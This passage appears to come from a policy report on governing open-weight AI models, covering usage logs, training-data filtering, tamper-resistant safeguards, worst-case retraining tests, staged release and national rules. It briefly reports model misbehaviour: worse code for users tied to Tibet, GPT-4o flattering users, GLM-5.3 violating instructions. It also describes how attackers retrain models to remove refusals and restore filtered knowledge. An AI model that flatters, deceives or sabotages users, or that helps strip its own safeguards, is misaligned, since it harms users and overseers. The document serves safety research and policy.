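DeepSeek would have been very unlikely to find this in its logs, because a single flawed program looks like any other. The pattern appears only when someone requests many similar programs with and without the political detail. DeepSeek could have run that comparison, but it had little reason to look for the fault and even less reason to announce it.

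Access to weights also lets outsiders test claims about how models work. Researchers retrained Qwen and other open models and found that subliminal learning largely disappeared under a different training method. According to Casper and colleagues, the release of R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the best available. Security testers can attack an open-weight model with the same tools a criminal would use, including further training to remove its refusals.

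A developer can get some of these benefits and still keep its weights private if it gives auditors full access. The UK AI Security Institute considers such audits one of the two most important ways to manage the risks of an open-weight release. But the developer chooses the auditors and can limit what they publish. R1's weights are public, so CrowdStrike didn't need DeepSeek's permission to test it, and a rival that doubted the result could repeat the tests.

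### Objections to central logs

Central monitoring requires a company to keep private conversations, and people outside its safety team may want them too. From May to September 2025, a US court order required OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. People who run a model at home avoid this risk because no company stores their conversations.

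The company that holds the logs decides which harms to look for, but it also sells the model, and evidence that its product hurts people is bad for business. Merck's reading of the rofecoxib trial and xAI's slow response to Grok's sexualised images both fit this pattern.

The same conflict leads companies to disclose selectively. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports about foreign propagandists, hackers, and rivals who copy their models. These reports are valuable, but outsiders can't check the figures or learn what the companies left out. If a company reports few cases of suicidal users receiving bad advice, readers can't tell whether such cases are rare or the company would rather not discuss them.

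These objections are strong reasons not to trust a developer's account of its own model, but weaker reasons to think logs are unnecessary, since outsiders can't learn how people use a model from its published weights either. Letting independent researchers study logs under strict privacy rules would address the conflict of interest more directly.

### Faults in models and patterns of use

Independent tests are best at finding faults that someone can reproduce by asking the right question. Logs are best at finding rare events and patterns that involve many requests:

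| Harm | Independent tests of the weights | Usage records |
|---|---|---|
| Worse code for customers in Tibet | Good, because testers can change one detail at a time | Poor unless someone already suspects it |
| Instructions for a weapon | Good at showing what the model will answer | Needed to learn whether anyone has asked |
| A dangerous answer once in a million requests | Poor without a clue to what causes it | Good if one company holds millions of requests |
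| A covert propaganda campaign | Almost useless | Good, as the October 2026 case showed |
| Harm from months of intimate conversation | Poor, because most tests are short | Partial, because the log omits what happened to the person |

The third row reflects how many prompts a tester would need to find a rare fault. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million fault at least once, a tester would need about 3 million random prompts, and would then have to recognise the bad answer among them. The logs of a busy service would contain several examples a day. Access to the weights helps if the tester can guess the cause, but many accidents come from situations nobody thought to test.

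The two kinds of evidence work best together. After CrowdStrike's report, DeepSeek could have searched any logs it kept to find the affected requests and warn the customers who had received flawed programs. A third-party host with logs could have done the same. People running R1 on their own machines had to hear about the problem and check their code themselves.

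## What can developers and lawmakers do to make up for the lost control?

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to do most of its safety work beforehand, because only the safeguards it builds into the weights will reach every copy. It can also delay publication for a while and watch how people use the model on its own servers. Lawmakers can require these steps, and they can regulate the companies that distribute models or run them for customers.

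### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

Removing a model's refusals doesn't help someone make a biological weapon if the model never learned the relevant biology. A developer can try to keep the model from learning it by filtering the training data, which means deleting documents on dangerous subjects before training begins.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this on language models with 6.9 billion weights, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter for the training data had two stages. First, a program searched each document for terms associated with biological threats and passed about 92% of documents without further checks. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then judge the rest. This second stage needed less than 1% as much computation as training the main model. For most of the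 data, however, the researchers skipped it and deleted everything the word search had caught, which also removed a good deal of harmless text.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with public multiple-choice questions on biology that could matter for weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, when guessing would score 25%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the harder of the two test formats, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

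The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on scientific papers about the missing subjects for 10,000 steps. In each step, the model processes a small batch of text and its weights are adjusted once. The filtered models still resisted relearning the material after about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much text as models whose safeguards were added only after training could withstand.

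That is good evidence that filtering outlasts other safeguards, but a determined group could do much more retraining. The 300 million tokens were about 1/1,800 of what the models were originally trained on, and the retraining took 17 hours on two processors. Casper and colleagues think it unclear whether the difficulty of finding suitable training data would hold attackers back. It might hold back amateurs, since anyone who can collect and recognise the right papers has already done part of the work they wanted the model to do.

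A more basic limit of filtering is that a model that doesn't know a subject can still use a text about it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. A model that can search the web could fetch such papers. Adding a safeguard after training made the models worse at using the supplied text, but nothing the researchers tried withstood someone who both retrained the model and gave it the papers.

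O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone with the same search tool could read the papers without a model, so the model may add little. This is only partly reassuring, because a good explanation of a difficult paper can help a beginner a lot. A model with knowledge of the field may also be better at finding the right paper, as human experts are, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

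OpenAI had less success with its filter, which removed some dangerous material from the training data of gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without that cut. Halving the data is probably too little when the same fact can appear in many documents. Companies rarely publish how much they filter, which makes it hard to learn from their results.

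Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out of training data than weapons biology because programmers need much of the same knowledge to secure their own code. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training GLM-5.2, and rewarded it for finding security flaws, among other tasks. Its score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Z.ai hadn't intended such a large increase, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and it wrote in the model card that the ability developed faster than expected. Filtering the original training text wouldn't have prevented this, since the model learned by practising.

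### Safeguards that resist retraining

If a model has already learned something dangerous, developers can also try to make its safeguards hard to remove. Some methods train the model to keep refusing dangerous requests even when somebody retrains it. Others try to make it forget a subject, which researchers call unlearning.

These methods have held up poorly in tests by researchers other than their inventors. Inventors often report that a defence survives retraining on thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that, in other researchers' tests, the best defence survived only several hundred steps of retraining and many failed within dozens. Those that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Tse and colleagues describe evidence that unlearning often hides knowledge instead of erasing it, so a little retraining on unrelated material can bring it back.

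Researchers have tested defences with different attacks and different measures of success, so a defence that looks better than another may only have faced an easier test. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of tests and applies nine attacks to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. Common tests should at least stop developers from advertising a safeguard because it withstood an attack they chose themselves.

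Even a defence that made retraining expensive would have a weakness, because only one person has to pay to retrain the model. If breaking the defence cost $10,000, it would deter a lone fraudster only until somebody with $10,000 broke it and shared a copy of the unprotected model.

Modest resistance to retraining would still be useful against accidental damage from harmless retraining. But in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, the safeguards added after training quickly stopped working when the researchers retrained the models on ordinary encyclopedia text. The same retraining did not affect the models whose training data had been filtered.

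Some researchers want to train models so that dangerous abilities are confined to separate parts, which the developer can withhold. Tse and colleagues note that this has worked only at small scale. A developer could also publish most of a model and keep a few layers on its own server, so that every request still passes through the developer's machines. Casper and colleagues warn that this makes the model slower and that attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. It also removes much of the benefit of open weights, since users would again need the developer's permission and have to send it data about their requests.

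### Testing the worst version others could make

Ordinary safety tests show how a model behaves as its developer made it. If anyone can change the weights, the developer also needs to know how dangerous a modified version could be.

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They first trained a copy of the model to stop refusing requests, and it lost little of its general ability. Then they used OpenAI's own methods to train it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

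On a set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but the retrained version beat the experts' score. A company that tested only the released model might have concluded it was harmless.

OpenAI still decided to publish. The retrained model scored lower than o3 on every internal biology test except one, where it scored one point higher. OpenAI had rated o3 below its threshold for high risk. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the retrained model roughly equalled o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. Training in hacking achieved little. None of the models, including o3, completed an attack on a simulated network without hints, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time.

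Wallace and colleagues probably made gpt-oss look worse than it was by comparing it with open-weight models that hadn't been given the same hostile training. They may also have made it look safer by using fairly small training sets and simple software for running the model as an agent, and by not putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also warned against judging a release only by its marginal risk.

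The study deserves credit for specifying the kind of attacker it considered, because a test that assumes an amateur with a laptop and one that assumes a state laboratory can produce opposite results for the same model. Zhang proposes that developers specify the attacker before testing, using six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. This would make it harder for a company to pick a weak attacker after seeing the results.

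When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported running such tests before release. Any such test also becomes outdated when training methods improve, as the jump in Qwen's mathematics ability showed.

### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives a few people access through its own servers, watches what they do, gives more people access, and publishes the weights last. Until then, the developer can log requests, change the safeguards or cancel the release.

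Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in this way. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking. Selected security partners tried the model first in controlled conditions, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and Tse and colleagues describe wider API access after that. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. The Chinese news site ifeng quotes the company as saying that it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation for this release.

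Z.ai presented the model as a "shield" for defenders and said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. It also acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with the weights after release. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their most capable hacking models to registered organisations indefinitely, whereas Z.ai's limits expired on a date it had set in advance.

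Two weeks is enough to find some problems. Skilled testers can try known tricks for getting past the model's refusals, measure its hacking ability and report flaws in important software. A public service with many users can also expose a common fault quickly, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o's flattery.

Rare faults are another matter, especially if few people have access. Suppose that 20 partners each send 1,000 requests a day for 14 days, or 280,000 in total. If the model gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests, the chance that even one appears is

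1 − (1 − 0.000001)²⁸⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 24%

and somebody would still have to notice it. Harm that builds up over months, such as a propaganda campaign or a user's growing dependence on a chatbot, would hardly have started.

A developer learns least about deliberate abuse from a short hosted period. It chooses partners it trusts, so their requests are little guide to what criminals will try. Opening the service to everyone does not solve this, because a criminal who knows the weights will be released in two weeks has a good reason to wait.

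Outsiders published several important findings about GLM-5.3 only after people could download it. CAISI released its assessment of the model's hacking ability 20 days after the weights came out. Twelve days later, Anthropic described how easily attackers could get past the model's safeguards. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its evaluation on 30 October, 63 days after the release. It found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). On the same day, Pogorelec reported Irregular's finding that the model violated instructions. Z.ai may have known some of this from its own tests. But if the three institutions had needed the same time with a hosted version, Z.ai would have had to wait about two months, not two weeks, to see their results before deciding whether to release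 the weights.

A longer wait would also have helped defenders. Fasano and colleagues say the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start of several months before attackers had a similar model. Z.ai's partners had two weeks, which is enough time to find flaws but little time to repair them across thousands of organisations.

Some people thought the concern was excessive. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites joint American and British tests in which Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack in 41 tasks, while the best hosted models, with their safeguards off, managed it in 20 on average. This is fair evidence about Kimi K3, but GLM-5.3 scored much higher on the same benchmark in Z.ai's own tests.

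Delay also makes researchers and small companies wait longer for the model, and a rival may publish first and win them as customers. A developer is more likely to accept these drawbacks for two weeks than for six months, which is probably why hosted periods are short.

### Green, yellow and red

In their framework of November 2026, which Concordia AI and Z.ai developed together, Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones:

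| Zone | Level of risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for versions that others have modified to cause harm | Publishes the weights with documentation and a way to report problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Releases in stages, limits access to vetted people, or keeps the model on its servers while deciding |
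| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a limit set for a danger such as biological weapons | Suspends or postpones the release |

If a model turns out to be too dangerous for open release after its weights are already public, the developer can't recall it. Others then have to limit the damage, for example by removing copies from model-hosting sites or strengthening the defenses of whatever the model could be used to attack.

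Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because more kinds of people can obtain it, use it where nobody oversees them, and train it to do more than the released version does. They would weigh these risks against society's ability to absorb harm.

A simple calculation shows how much difference the missing safeguards can make. Let A be the number of people who attempt some serious harm with a model, b the share whom the developer blocks, and s the chance that the model's help leads to success for someone who isn't blocked. The expected number of successes is

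H = A × (1 − b) × s

As an invented example, if people make 1,000 attempts to misuse a hosted model, the developer blocks 95% of them, and each remaining attempt has a 2% chance of success, about one will succeed. If the developer publishes the weights and can no longer block anyone, about 20 will succeed. To bring that back down to one, the developer would have to make the model so much less helpful for misuse that each attempt had only a 0.1% chance of success. Publication may also increase the number of attempts, because logging will no longer deter people.

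The calculation leaves out the benefit to defenders, which Tse and colleagues give as a reason thresholds might rise over time. If hospitals use an open-weight model to repair their systems, s falls for attackers as well. This will probably happen quickly enough for some dangers but not others, since nobody can patch the human immune system the way software makers patch a flaw.

The framework is weak at its most important point, the line between yellow and red for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues give no number for it and ask instead for an overall judgement, which the company that wants to publish makes. They use GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release but don't say which zone it was in. They also recommend lighter checks for models well below the best hosted ones. A model that could help with a weapon would then need less scrutiny once hosted models were well ahead of it, although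 it would be just as useful to a criminal. Their advice to review the cumulative effect of releases only partly addresses this problem.

### European rules

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models whether or not their weights are public. It exempts openly licensed models from some paperwork, but not if they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaches a year later.

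The threshold misses some capable models. A common estimate of training computation is

operations ≈ 6 × weights used for each token × training tokens

DeepSeek's V3, the basis of R1, uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ for stricter duties. The European Commission can designate such a model as subject to those duties on other grounds, but the developer doesn't have to assume that they apply.

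A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that, because misuse of open-weight models is hard to monitor, the code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on a model. The code calls for safeguards that can withstand retraining, and one option it lists is to withhold the weights at first. For monitoring after release, it suggests methods that don't require logs, such as collecting user feedback and watching public forums and code repositories.

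Incident reporting works less well without central monitoring. Under the code, a developer should report a death linked to its model within 10 days, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. Those periods start when the developer learns that its model was involved, and the developer of an open-weight model may never find out. The rule may even discourage developers from looking hard for incidents involving their models.

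European law covers some people who modify models, but mostly large companies. Someone who changes a model substantially can become responsible for it as a new provider. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original. O'Brien and colleagues' attempt to restore dangerous knowledge used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, so it would have been about 600 times too small to meet that threshold. Removing refusals usually takes even less computation.

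Mistral committed to the code, but Meta, then the best-known Western publisher of open weights, refused to sign it and argued that it went further than the Act. Companies that refuse must still comply with the law, but they have to find their own way to show that they do.

### American and Chinese rules

The United States has relied mainly on disclosure and voluntary testing. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's frontier-model law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks but doesn't forbid them to release weights. The federal testing framework of August 2026 is voluntary, so American developers of open-weight models can get a second assessment before release but don't have to.

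A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. Developers of open-weight models objected that they couldn't shut down other people's copies, so legislators limited the duty to copies under the developer's control. This made the duty possible to meet, but it exempted the copies that people were most worried about. The governor vetoed the amended bill.

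China regulates services more than weights. Its 2023 Interim Measures apply to generative AI offered to the public in mainland China. Özcan and colleagues note that the Measures cover both open and closed models but concentrate on issues such as content control and intellectual property. A company that finds someone using its service for illegal activity must restrict or cut off the user, keep records and report to the authorities. This puts the duty on whoever runs the model, who can see the requests. The Measures do little about someone who runs the same model privately or in another country.

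China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, gives more specific advice on open models in its AI Safety Governance Framework. Tse and colleagues report that it asks developers and open-source communities to agree common rules, tell users about the risks and their own responsibilities, and state which uses they prohibit. These are recommendations, and honest users are the most likely to follow them. Meta's licence for Llama prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues point out that Chinese researchers allegedly used a Llama model for military purposes anyway.

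### Rules for hosts and cloud companies

For models above some level of ability, a law could require hubs, hosts and cloud companies to check customers' identities and monitor use. It could also make hosts warn one another when they ban somebody.

Such rules would work best for models too large to run at home. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights. Stored at one byte each, they take up 753 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of combined memory in eight H100 processors. Most users therefore have to go through a company that could ask who they are.

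Z.ai wrote a weak version of this idea into its licence. According to ifeng, a company with annual revenue above $10 billion must undergo a security review before offering GLM-5.3 as a service to others. The rule covers the largest cloud companies, which already have security teams and reputations to protect, but exempts smaller hosts, where a banned customer is more likely to go next.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report large training runs that could produce dangerous models. Such a rule might reveal a group building its own model, but running downloaded weights needs far less computing power and wouldn't stand out. A cloud company can see that a customer has rented eight processors for a week without knowing whether the customer is designing a vaccine or attacking a bank. The company could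 find out by inspecting the work, but customers rent private machines partly to avoid such inspection.

Stricter rules also favour large companies. Amazon can afford lawyers and identity checks, while a small host may have to close. If customers then return to a few large providers, monitoring improves but competition suffers. Some customers will move to hosts in countries without the rules. Others will run models on their own computers as smaller models become more capable.

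### Export controls and free speech

A government can stop a company from offering a hosted model abroad, as the United States did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But people in any country can download published weights, so an export control on open weights would in practice be a ban on publishing them.

American export law generally doesn't apply to information that anyone can obtain freely. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but likewise exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

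A ban on publishing would also face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish encryption software, and a federal appeals panel agreed in 1999 that its source code was a form of expression. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said the government could still regulate it because of what it does.

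Supporters of open weights can argue that researchers publish weights to share results, much as they publish code. But nobody can read 753 billion numbers the way a programmer reads source code to learn an idea, so a court might see weights mainly as a working machine. Even then, the government would probably need better evidence of danger than it had for the Fable 5 order. A narrow rule for a model that failed a serious test would be easier to defend than a ban on all large models.

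The practical objection to banning the publication of weights is stronger than the legal one. In early December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was Chinese. If the United States had banned American companies from publishing weights, criminals anywhere could still have downloaded Kimi. If China had stopped its companies, the best remaining open-weight model might have been Amazon's Ergo, which was only about 80 days further behind on Raschka's figures. A ban in one country therefore achieves little unless that country's developers are ahead, and even then it helps only until somebody else catches up.

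American developers would bear much of the harm. Businesses that wanted to run a model privately would choose a Chinese one, and researchers would lose the models they can examine most freely. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. Nobody has measured the separate contribution of AI models well, but the software figure suggests the losses could be large.

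An agreement between the United States and China would avoid some of these problems, and it wouldn't have to cover most models. The two governments could agree on which test results should delay a release and let each other's institutes run the tests. Özcan and colleagues found no common international standard in 2025, and Tse and colleagues still called shared thresholds an urgent need in late 2026. Each government would also have to trust the other not to keep a dangerous model for its own use.

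Lawmakers can also make attacks harder without such an agreement. Tse and colleagues mention requiring companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. Such a check can stop a customer whether the instructions came from a hosted model, a downloaded one or a textbook. Nothing similar exists for fake nude pictures, which a person can make entirely on one computer.
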